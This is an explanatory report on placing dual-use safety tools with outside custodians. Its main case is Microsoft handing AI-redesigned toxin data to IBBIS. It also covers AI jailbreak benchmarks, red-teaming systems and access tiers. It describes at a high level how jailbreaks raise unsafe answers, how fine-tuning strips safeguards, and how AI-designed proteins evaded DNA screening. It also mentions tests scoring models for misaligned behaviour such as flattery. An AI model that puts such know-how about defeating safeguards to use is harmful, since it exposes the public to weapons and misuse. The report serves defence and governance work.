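# Handing a dual-use safety tool to an outside custodian

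## What outside custody of a safety tool means

Outside custody means that the developer of a piece of software, a data set or an AI model hands it to a separate organisation, which holds it and takes responsibility for who may use it. Developers have reason to consider this when a tool that finds or measures a danger would also help someone cause it. The best-documented example comes from biosecurity. In AI, proposals and related practices illustrate parts of the problem, but none is a complete handover.

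A benchmark for jailbreaks shows the difficulty. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model past its safeguards to answer a request it would normally refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, gave 264 hazardous requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, to eight models whose weights anyone can download. It then repeated the test with the same requests rewritten using known jailbreaks, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. A model's developer needs to know that difference, but the rewritten requests used to measure it are also a tested way to get dangerous answers from models that nobody can patch centrally.

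MLCommons published its scoring rubric and overall grades but withheld the prompts, templates, code and detailed settings. It treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm its release could realistically cause. Publishing the prompts would also undermine the test, because a good score might show only that a developer had trained on them.

*AVISE* (2026), which introduces a framework for testing the security of AI systems, defends publishing such tools on the ground that, if defenders stopped, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. This seems right as an argument against a general ban, but it does not justify releasing every set of working attacks. Maple and colleagues offer a more useful test for individual releases, which is whether the release merely documents a weakness or materially cuts the effort and expertise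 needed to exploit it.

Deletion fails for different reasons. MLCommons collected all of its jailbreaks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so destroying the collection would remove only the assembled, working copy and leave the attacks in circulation. Outsiders would also have to take the developer's word for the results. MLCommons therefore keeps the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one of its member organisations has already reviewed the attack implementations. This works as long as MLCommons exists, can guard the material, and keeps the trust of the people who read its scores. Outside custody is for a developer that can no longer count on all three conditions.

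### Terms

A *safety tool* is software, data or a model whose purpose is to find, measure or reduce a danger. It is *dual-use* if it is useful for protection or research but could also be used to cause serious harm. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of scanning a codebase for flaws, which helps people who want to fix them but could also be the first step of an attack. The *developer* is the person or organisation that built the tool and holds it before the handover. The *custodian* is the outside organisation that holds it afterwards and is responsible for access to it. A *user* is anyone the custodian allows to use the tool or receive part of it. A *fallback plan* is an arrangement the developer makes in advance that takes effect only if its preferred plan fails.

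An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, whether or not a file is stolen. Even without any attack prompts, a table of scores could show an attacker which model's safeguards are weakest on questions about weapons. For indiscriminate weapons, MLCommons expects to publish, at most, results pooled over all the models in a benchmark. Securing the files does not contain the hazard if the custodian's staff can discuss their contents publicly.

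### What custody is not

In an open release, anyone may take a copy and nobody is responsible for who has access. A commercial licence lets paying customers use the tool while the vendor keeps it. Mozilla's AI security team does both. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the team released a scanner under an open-source licence with 179 community probes, which are ready-made test attacks, and six more from its bug bounty programme. It also offers companies a managed edition with nearly 500 probes that it has not yet made public. Mozilla decides when to publish those probes, without any outside body taking part.

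An outside test transfers even less, because the developer keeps the model and the tester leaves with only findings. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recounts that developers have worked this way with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation before releasing models. OpenAI has since gone further than a single test, though it still holds the models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four independent evaluators will get access to model checkpoints, source code and training data inside the company, with longer engagements to follow.

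A developer's own programme for vetted customers comes closest to outside custody, but the developer itself checks the users. OpenAI offered European regulators access to new AI cyber tools and Anthropic held back, according to TechRadar's *Who decides when a cyber AI tool is safe to deploy?*, and each company made that choice itself. Admitting only vetted users, under stated conditions, is called *managed access*. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* addresses its recommendations to funders, developers and hosting platforms. A custodian will almost certainly want managed access, but developers can also use it without a custodian.

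### Three reasons for a handover

**The developer closes or runs out of money.** TrueMedia.org was a nonprofit that offered AI tools for spotting deepfakes before the 2024 US elections. Its founder, Oren Etzioni, told GeekWire (*TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open-source its AI deepfake detector*) that the high cost of the service contributed to the decision to shut it. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, which did not fit its charter. In *Open source release* (2025), TrueMedia released its detection models and the full source code of its web application under a licence that allows commercial use. GeekWire later reported that Georgetown University announced only after this release that its researchers would take over development. Georgetown's McCourt School also named TrueMedia's former product manager as a member of the new team.

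Releasing a deepfake detector openly before handing it to a custodian may do little damage, although a forger can use the detector to check a fake before posting it. That order would be wrong for a collection of working attacks, because the custodian could no longer control who has copies.

Nonprofits in general have little guidance on this when they close. In a 2025 Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Jim Fruchterman and Steve Francis urge closing nonprofits to release as much as they can under open licences and delete confidential client data. They accept that in rare cases a database should go to a trusted steward, as has happened with records of human rights abuses. They also say that the nonprofit sector has no model for looking after sensitive data sets of this kind, and that their playbook has to be simple because the people carrying it out will be short of time and probably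 losing their jobs.

Delay is riskier if the developer becomes insolvent, because the tool may then no longer be its own to give. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that a US bankruptcy estate takes in virtually all the debtor's legal and equitable interests on the day of filing, and that it is hard to tell which parts of an AI product these include, because proprietary code is mixed with licensed components and other firms' infrastructure. Third Bit's *Governance, Assets, and State* recommends treating the handover as a transfer of chosen assets and obligations, because a custodian that took over the whole legal entity would also take on its unknown liabilities.

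A developer may hand over a tool because it cannot keep the tool safe from theft. A small research group may have no defence against a determined thief, and security is a concern for larger organisations too. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI, a government institute, published an update on the security of its environment for testing dangerous capabilities, including the work that remains. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker questioned how long a company could hold out against a state trying to steal its technology. Poor security at the developer justifies a handover only if the custodian is harder to steal from. If the developer keeps a copy, a thief can target either copy.

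**The developer's own interest makes its results hard to trust.** This concern applies even when the tool is not dangerous. Anthropic passed the development of Petri, its openly available set of alignment tests, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people would see the results as neutral. The concern is greater when the material is dangerous. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that AI companies grade the severity of jailbreaks against their own models, often by unpublished rubrics, and have a reputational motive to grade low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so the complaint comes from inside the industry. It rests largely on their own experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported to xAI a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he got only an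 automated reply.

### The powers that make up control

These reasons do not all require handing over the same things. A developer that is closing must pass on everything. One with weak security needs to get rid of the files but could still direct their use, while one with a credibility problem might keep a copy but give up its say over changes and access. The table therefore separates "control" into distinct powers and shows one possible way to divide them among the parties. This division is illustrative and does not describe an existing agreement.

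| Power | What its holder can do | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | License, sell or give away the legal rights | Developer |
| Holding a copy | Keep the files | Custodian |
| Using | Run the tool or read its contents | Users, on the custodian's machines |
| Admitting users | Decide who gets access | Custodian, on the advice of an expert panel |
| Changing | Correct, extend or update the tool | An outside maintainer |
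| Sharing onward | Pass a copy, or part of one, to someone else | Custodian, with the developer's written consent |
| Withdrawing access | End a user's access | Custodian |
| Destroying | Erase every copy | Custodian, on the developer's instruction |

If the developer has ceased to exist, its three entries in the last column need another name.

A contract can secure some of these powers better than others. Anyone with a copy of the tool can in practice use it, alter it and pass it on, whatever the agreement forbids, and withdrawing their access means asking for the files back. This is why it is attractive to let people use a tool without giving them a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on the release of advanced open-weight models, recommends environments in which researchers can work with a model without access to its raw weights. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes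 a small experiment that aimed to protect both sides. With staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, OpenMined tested a model against a biology data set hosted by AISI inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip that keeps outsiders from reading what it processes. An open model stood in for Anthropic's own, so the pilot tested whether the method can run much more than whether either party would trust it with its secrets.

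A developer can also keep its model but share with a government the power to decide who uses it. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), OpenAI limited the June 2026 preview of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to a few partners vetted by the US government, then opened it to the public on 9 July after the White House approved.

Legal duties divide in a similar way. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that, under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a new company can replace the original provider of a particular AI system. The original provider must still cooperate and give the new one the information and technical access it needs to meet its obligations under the Act. The rule has exceptions and concerns high-risk systems, so many safety tools will fall outside it. But it shows that a developer can stop being the legal provider of a system and still have a duty to help the company that takes over.

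### Fallback plans and published promises

A developer can plan a handover from the start or keep one in reserve. Tennison (2026), in *Why we’re winding up in 2027*, describes an orderly ending. When she set up Connected by Data, she gave it a maximum lifespan of three to five years. Staff and funders of such an organisation know roughly when it will end and can budget for that. A handover kept in reserve has to work at an unplanned time, quite possibly after the money and staff have gone, and the custodian must stay ready for an event that may never happen. It also needs a *trigger*, the stated event that puts the plan into effect. Without one, a developer in trouble can keep believing that its preferred plan has not failed yet.

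Several AI companies have promised in their published safety policies to strengthen safeguards, including security, once a model shows a given dangerous capability. A fallback plan could use the same kind of condition, but under these policies the same company keeps the model and protects it more heavily. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, as long as the company exists, it will not delete the weights of any model it has released. *Proof of Retention*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody can check whether a company keeps such a promise. The promise also ends with the company, which is when an outside custodian would matter most.

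Eight targeted searches of the web, research preprints and news found no AI project that has publicly promised to hand a dangerous safety tool to an outside custodian if a stated event occurs. The searches were not exhaustive, and private contracts may contain such promises.

The closest AI proposal is the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for. It would collect jailbreak reports year-round, grade them on a common scale, and notify every affected company at once under a limited embargo. It might also securely host shared data sets that companies could use to train their defences. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has helped researchers and vendors fix software flaws since 1988. Such a body would hold dangerous material from many sources and would need most of the powers in the table. But researchers would send it their findings routinely, and the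 proposal does not require developers to hand over a tool when their own plans fail.

Biosecurity has a published term with the right conditional form. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company's arrangement with the nonprofit IBBIS provides for trusted organisations to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. That condition applies to the transfer from one custodian to the next.

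## How Microsoft placed its DNA-screening test material with IBBIS

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is a nonprofit based in Geneva. Since October 2025, scientists have had to ask IBBIS for certain data and code from a study led by Microsoft. The study tested the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. The case therefore belongs to biosecurity, although AI tools produced the dangerous material.

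### The gap in the checks on DNA orders

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a supplier. The supplier checks the customer and runs the order through screening software, which traditionally looks for similarity to known toxins and pathogens. Companies in the United States began doing this voluntarily, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes two decades in which regulation never quite settled. Seven suppliers formed a consortium in 2006 to harmonise their checks, but it depended on volunteer labour and eventually became inactive, while a later body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, survived. The federal government later made screening a condition of research funding, but an executive order overturned that requirement in mid-2025. Any fix to the software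 therefore had to spread mostly by agreement among competing companies.

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist with a background in protein engineering, whether freely available AI design tools could alter a toxic protein's sequence so that it kept its structure but screening software no longer recognised it. They called the work the Paraphrase Project because it resembled rewording a sentence. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer, and the filters of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, failed to detect them.

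A larger team then repeated the test with 72 proteins, most of them toxins. *Science* published the results on 2 October 2025. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences and that updated versions did much better.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, call the gap's true severity unclear because the team worked only on computers. They ran laboratory tests using harmless proteins as stand-ins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, find the results reassuring because the AI tools in that experiment may not be good enough to produce proteins that still work and also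 get past the updated software. The material IBBIS holds may therefore be less dangerous than its makers first feared, at least until the design tools improve.

### From secret repair to public paper

Horvitz quietly sent the first results to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office described the finding as the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a cybersecurity term for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. The team followed the usual cybersecurity practice of keeping such a flaw secret until a fix is ready. It organised itself like a computer emergency response team, the model that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the AI industry to adopt for jailbreaks.

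Jacob Beal, whose employer RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, asked the group whom to tell in the meantime. They decided to include people who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Beal told Microsoft that when someone is already in the room, "there's no point in trying to erect a door ..." This is a sensible way to avoid useless secrecy, but it selects people by skill, and a skilled person may still be untrustworthy.

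In a Microsoft Research podcast released in October 2025, Wittmann recalled that the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two, and that the team wrote its initial paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what the published version should contain and how to release the rest.

Microsoft describes the work as a "two-year confidential project", but the team briefed the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium around July 2024 and posted a preprint that December. In the preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues described the weakness and reported that the patched tools caught, on average, 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. Anyone could therefore read about the problem some ten months before *Science* published the work.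 The team still withheld the detailed material, which was of some use to an attacker because the patches did not catch everything and a supplier might not have installed them.

### The disagreement over disclosure

Before submitting to *Science*, the authors consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave them contradictory advice. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the authors, said on the podcast that people at one extreme thought scientists should never share this kind of information because the consequences of an engineered pandemic would be so grave. People at the other extreme thought nobody could build defences without it.

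Companies that write screening software need realistic examples of what it misses, but those same examples would save an attacker work. The authors compromised by withholding the more sensitive details from their manuscript and explaining the omissions. The peer reviewers then asked for some of those details anyway.

This put the authors in a difficult position, because Carter notes that most scientific journals, and many funders, require open data and tools as a condition of publishing results. Microsoft could have kept the files and answered requests itself, but Horvitz wanted a gatekeeper that would last indefinitely. He took the idea to Alexanian and her colleagues at IBBIS, who refined it with him, and *Science* accepted it. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed managing an information hazard through tiered access, which requires stricter checks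 for more dangerous material.

The authors decided which items to restrict by asking what harm someone might do with each one and whether publishing it would add any risk, given what was already public. MLCommons similarly weighs a jailbreak's release by the effort it would save an attacker. Asking about added risk can also favour openness. Alexanian said that a lot of information absent from the preprint went back into the *Science* paper. She also saw a benefit in publishing real data. Scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design told her that the preprint convinced them more than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity, which often had little data.

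### What IBBIS agreed to do

IBBIS did not yet exist when Horvitz and Wittmann found the weakness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security nonprofit, launched it as an independent organisation in Munich on 15 February 2024 (NTI 2024). According to NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science*, it did so because governments had not managed to oversee fast-moving bioscience adequately. IBBIS, the custodian of a permanent programme, was less than twenty months old when the *Science* paper appeared.

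Alexanian described three tiers of withheld material. The first holds the redesigned protein sequences, which would save someone from having to set up the design tools. The next adds a record of whether the screening software flagged each sequence. The most restricted tier holds ready-to-run code for the whole process. Microsoft describes the range a little differently, starting from low-risk summaries, so the exact boundaries are unclear. The middle tier is a useful example for anyone sorting their own material, because a list that is moderately risky by itself becomes more dangerous once the test results are attached.

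Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use of the data, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The authors modelled the review on the checks that DNA suppliers already make on their customers. Alexanian said that they had concentrated on what should rule a person out, and that most people with a reason to see the data should be able to get it. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think those reasons are wrong.

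Before receiving anything, an approved user signs an agreement tailored to the request, which includes a promise not to disclose the material. Once the user has a copy, IBBIS depends on the user's honesty and computer security, and on the threat of legal action. The promise could also restrict what the user can publish. For example, a scientist who finds an error in the study might have to describe it without showing the sequences that prove it.

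The arrangement allows material to be declassified, or moved to a less restricted tier or into the open, once its danger has fallen. In his account, Horvitz does not say who would decide this or by what test. The decision may be hard because the danger can rise or fall. Better screening makes an old collection of sequences less useful to an attacker, but Wittmann and colleagues expect software that relies on similarity to become less effective as AI design tools improve. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a co-author, pointed out on the podcast that the project's tools were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the study every six months. Regular repeats would also give IBBIS evidence to use when it reviews the tiers.

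Horvitz does not name the "trusted organizations" that would take over from IBBIS under the succession clause. The suppliers' consortium of 2006 shows why a young body needs such a clause, but without a named successor, someone would still have to find a willing organisation while IBBIS was failing.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material, distributing it and running the access programme in perpetuity. Horvitz says he took the idea from the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford, whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university does. However, Stanford will very probably exist in fifty years with or without that study, and nobody can be as confident about IBBIS, which was founded in 2024.

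The handover was not a fallback plan, since Microsoft was not closing and no stated event triggered it. The original team also kept using the material, and Wittmann and colleagues built their 2026 experiments from sequences generated for the first study. IBBIS gained a copy and, through its committee, the power to admit users. A developer that is closing, by contrast, could not count on its staff being available afterwards to explain how the code works.

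### What the work may cost the custodian

Horvitz describes the arrangement from the donor's side. Carter's framework for managed access, which NTI published in January 2026, may describe it from the custodian's side in one of its six case studies, which don't name the organisations. The first concerns a "small, international organization" that has a tool for generating disguised sequences to test DNA screening, along with data sets of those sequences and of the screening software's successes and failures. The organisation was considering tiers of access, and it planned to ask applicants for proof of identity, a link to the life sciences and a reasonable explanation of why they wanted the material.

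The organisation in the case study looks very much like IBBIS, but this is an inference. The framework discusses the Microsoft arrangement by name elsewhere and does not connect the two. The case study also credits the organisation with developing the tool, whereas Microsoft's scientists built the first version. The co-authorship of IBBIS staff could explain this discrepancy.

If the organisation is IBBIS, the case study describes its work before the arrangement was complete. The organisation named resources as a key challenge. It had already spent staff time on the plan and expected to spend more on checking each user. It also expected legal fees for getting the data use agreements right and dealing with export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and information abroad. The terms of the agreements were still being developed. The organisation wanted guidance on how much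 access to allow at each level of risk, quicker ways to verify people, and sample agreements to copy, which suggests it was drafting most of this from scratch.

By contrast, people at US national laboratories told Carter they were confident that their institutions already had the computers, lawyers and vetting staff for managed access. But one interviewee doubted that a platform run from the United States would suit resources meant for users around the world. A small body in Geneva may win foreign scientists' trust more easily, but it has to buy or build the capacity that a national laboratory already has. The case study does not mention an endowment, so it does not show whether Microsoft's money covers these costs.

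### A second set of data

The arrangement now also covers data from a follow-up study that Wittmann and colleagues published in July 2026, which tested the patched screening tools under harder conditions. Two of the four tools held up without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on the originals. The researchers published their main results openly but withheld the supplementary data as a potential information hazard, directing anyone who wants them to IBBIS.

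This is modest evidence that the arrangement is useful to the people who designed it. They did not have to negotiate a new system for the second paper, which is what Wittmann had hoped for when he said on the podcast that the next team should not need another year and a half. But all twelve people who wrote the *Science* paper also wrote the follow-up, with one additional coauthor, so the reuse does not show that anyone else has adopted the model. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already talking to other holders of hazardous biological data about a similar process.

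The new deposit also shows that a custodian's workload can grow. Each further study adds files to store, requests to judge and decisions about when to declassify, and an endowment that Microsoft sized for one collection might not cover several.

### Objections and the authors' replies

IBBIS has a stake in the study whose test material it controls. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists twelve contributors, including Alexanian of IBBIS, and most of the others work for organisations that make screening software or sell DNA. A critic who wants to check the study must therefore apply to an organisation whose employee helped to write it. The 2026 follow-up found real differences between screening tools but identifies them only by numbered provider, so a DNA supplier cannot tell from the results which product to buy. There may be good security reasons for this, but the companies concerned also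 have a commercial reason to prefer it.

The authors' best answer to the conflict of interest is the expert committee and the promise to give reasons for a refusal. These would be good safeguards if the committee were independent of the study and of the companies in it, but neither Horvitz's nor Alexanian's October 2025 account names its members. The right to answer a refusal also helps less than it might, because the answer goes back to IBBIS. Because Alexanian is involved, IBBIS does understand the material well enough to judge what a given user could do with it. An outside appeal for refused applicants would keep that advantage and remove most of the conflict.

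Critics can also object that nobody outside the team can repeat the study exactly without permission. Horvitz replies that approved researchers can both replicate and extend the work, and that the system provides "responsible access" in place of secrecy. Another reply, based on Alexanian's account, is that the project used openly available design tools, so a skilled group could build its own version of the experiment and check the general finding without applying to anyone. But a skilled attacker could do the same. The restrictions mainly slow down people with less skill or less time, and the team claims little more for them than that. Alexanian said only that the withheld material "might" make harm easier.

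The promise of perpetual funding is harder to assess because Microsoft gives no figure for the endowment, so outsiders cannot compare its likely income with the cost of staff, lawyers and secure storage. Horvitz in effect replies by citing the Stanford precedent, which shows that donors can fund a programme this way but doesn't establish that Microsoft gave enough.

How the process works in practice is also unknown. Alexanian called it a pilot and asked people who fail to get access to tell IBBIS why. She and Horvitz were speaking as the scheme opened and gave no number of requests, and the 2026 follow-up does not report how many people had applied or succeeded. Even a published count would need interpreting, because a handful of requests might mean that few people need the data, or that the forms and non-disclosure terms put off scientists whom the committee would have approved.

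## Deciding what to hand over and in what form

A developer can divide most tools into parts that differ in how much harm they could do, and a custodian can then hold each part under its own rules, as IBBIS does with its tiers. The form of the transfer matters as much as its contents, because sending out copies, running the tool for other people, and maintaining software that is already public are different jobs for a custodian.

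### The parts of a tool

Carter divides an AI model into code, training data and weights. Reviewers can often judge a developer's contribution from the code alone, which contains the model's architecture and algorithms but must be trained on data to become a working model. Someone with the code, the data, and enough skill and computing power can build a model as good as the original. Withholding only the weights therefore works as long as attackers cannot afford the training, and more of them will be able to as computing gets cheaper.

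If the training data are not public, restricting access to them also restricts access to the model. One of Carter's interviewees described a biological AI tool as simply a condensed form of its data. A custodian that restricts a model but gives its data to anyone who asks may therefore be giving away most of the model.

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights and the code can run the model, train it further and pass it on.

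Safety tools also produce outputs, such as attack prompts or redesigned DNA sequences, and records of which defences failed against them. A record of failures may be the most dangerous small file in the collection. It can fit in a spreadsheet, takes no computing power to use, and shows which attack to try on which target. It is also what a defender most needs to fix anything. A developer with little time to prepare a handover should probably separate this file first, because a custodian that receives everything in one folder will find it hard to share the harmless parts.

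### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are an ordinary computer file. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot turn it off. Removing the file from a website does not affect copies people already have. Carter expects that once a developer has openly shared every component of a model, some version of it will probably always be available.

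Safeguards built into the model do not solve this. *Beyond the Binary* explains that people with the weights can remove safeguards with little money or effort by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new data). Well-meaning users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Licence terms are hard to enforce too. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

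After publishing a model, a developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. If the model runs only on the host's machines, one change reaches every user at once. A developer in doubt therefore has a reason to start with the more restrictive form, since the custodian can still publish the tool later but cannot withdraw it once it is published. The same applies to a list of attack prompts, which is smaller than most models and easier to copy.

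### NTI's four risk levels

Carter sorts biological AI tools into four levels according to how much their capabilities would help someone cause harm. Who may have access to a tool depends on its level and on whether the user receives the full model or reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets the user's software send requests to a model on someone else's machine. API access is a form of *hosted access*, in which people use the tool without receiving a copy.

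| Risk level | Example | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
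| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access it |

From level 2 upwards, hosting relaxes the checks by one level. Carter's reason is that a host can watch how people use the tool, screen their requests and keep the safeguards in place. Even simple monitoring, such as counting each user's queries, can reveal unusual behaviour. A custodian that hosts a tool but never looks at the logs therefore should not get the lighter checks.

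A tool can move up a level if it was trained on new experimental data that nobody else has, produces working designs unlike anything found in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Carter also matches the licence to the level. An ordinary open-source licence may suit level 1. At level 2, the licence should let recipients share the tool only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, it should forbid sharing and perhaps require a real signature instead of a click on "I agree".

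Some companies already offer one tool in two forms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein structure prediction model, through a server, and lets academic and other noncommercial users download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. These examples show that split access is practical. Carter notes that commercial interests influence such choices along with safety, so the companies may not have chosen the right access for each form.

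The levels are rough. Carter says that there is no established method for assigning them, and that many developers lack the expertise or money for a full risk assessment. A custodian should therefore ask how the developer chose a level and be free to change it.

### Five levels for data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a parallel scheme for controlling data before anyone trains a model on them. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) sort data by what an AI model could learn from them, and each level adds controls to those of the level below.

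| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity |
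| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, severe or resistant to treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

For BDL-3 and BDL-4, Bloomfield and colleagues want the data kept inside trusted research environments. Researchers bring their code to the data, run it on locked-down machines, and take away only results that a reviewer has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already gives researchers access to health records this way. If someone trains a model on high-hazard data inside the environment, the operator should also keep the raw weights from leaving, which fits the interviewee's remark about models as condensed data.

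Early evidence suggests that controlling data can limit what a model can do. ESM3 did worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left viral proteins out of the training set. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model predicted poorly how well variants of human viruses would survive and spread. But some of the people behind the BDL proposal later fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses and recovered part of the missing ability. Leaving out data therefore protects an open model only while attackers cannot get the data elsewhere.

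The scheme also assumes that a dangerous model needs data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, and that the scheme's levels would need revising if this approach proved good enough. They restrict only new data, since nobody can take back what is already public.

### Applying both schemes to an AI tool

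Both schemes were designed for biology, so they need some adapting for AI. Suppose a small laboratory has built a red-teaming system, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, and now needs a custodian for it. The system is laid out like Petri, the open test system whose development Anthropic gave to Meridian Labs. Anthropic says that in Petri, a researcher writes seed instructions in plain language, an auditor model acts them out in conversation with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcripts. The laboratory has gone further than Petri by training its auditor on attacks that worked. The levels suggested below are illustrative.

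The code that passes messages between the models belongs at level 1, because Petri already gives everyone something similar. The laboratory can publish it.

Most seed instructions would also be at level 1 or 2, since a request to test whether a model flatters its users wouldn't help an attacker. Instructions that describe a weapons scenario in detail need more care. MLCommons also worries that developers will train on a published test. Neither biological scheme covers that risk, so the laboratory may want to restrict even harmless instructions.

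The scoring rubric looks safe enough to publish, as MLCommons did with its own. A trained judge model is riskier to publish, because someone automating the search for jailbreaks needs a way to recognise success, and a good judge provides one. Level 2 seems about right for the judge model.

The attack prompts that trained the auditor are a data set, so the BDL scheme is the better guide. Bloomfield and colleagues place unlabelled viral sequences at BDL-1 and sequences labelled with their function at BDL-2 or above. By the same reasoning, a list of prompts needs light control, and much tighter control if it is marked with success rates. Prompts that the auditor has refined until they get past current safeguards resemble the enhanced variants at BDL-4.

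The auditor's weights have all three of Carter's aggravating features. They come from new test results, they generate attacks nobody has written before, and they work on many targets. This puts them at level 4, so a custodian should host them and not send out copies.

A transcript in which a target model gave accurate instructions for a weapon stays dangerous even after the model's developer fixes the jailbreak. The record of which attack worked on which model, however, is most dangerous before the fix and may be nearly harmless afterwards. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend storing only what a project needs in secure environments, with a preference for summaries over raw material. The laboratory could follow this by keeping the scores and deleting the harmful answers before the handover.

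An AI tool may need tighter control than a biological tool at the same nominal level. Someone who designs a dangerous protein on a computer still has to make it, and Carter notes that DNA suppliers apply stricter checks to orders for dangerous sequences than the framework requires even at its highest level. A working jailbreak needs no laboratory or supplier. The company hosting the target model may notice the attack, but nobody monitors a model running on the attacker's own computer.

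### Comparing the forms of transfer

Each form of transfer hands over a different set of powers. The usual arrangement is shown in the table, though a contract could change it. The table also includes publication and deletion, because a developer should compare any kind of custody with these alternatives.

| Form | Who holds a copy | Who admits users | Who can change the tool | Can the parties undo it? |
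|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone | Nobody | Anyone, in their own copy | No |
| Donating development of an open tool | Anyone | Nobody | The new maintainer, for the official version | Yes, by agreement |
| Donating under a restricted licence | The custodian and licensed users | The custodian, within the licence | Whoever the licence names | Only if every holder returns or erases its copy |
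| Hosted access | The custodian | The custodian | The custodian | Yes, except for results already given out |
| Encrypted queries | The custodian | The custodian | The custodian or an expert panel | Yes, except for answers already given out |
| Transfer to a government body | The government body | The government body or its sponsor | The government body | Only if the government agrees |
| Deletion | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | No |

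**Donating development.** Petri is the clearest recent AI case. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025 and tested it on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation very provisional, but a reader could still reasonably question a ranking in which the company that wrote the test finished first.

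IT Brief New Zealand reported the handover of Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026 and connected it to a wider debate over who should control the tools for testing AI. Anthropic wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral, and it compared the handover to its donation of the Model Context Protocol to the Linux Foundation. Petri's third version, announced at the same time, separates the auditor from the target so that users can adapt each one. An add-on called Dish makes the tests more realistic by using a model's real system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it.

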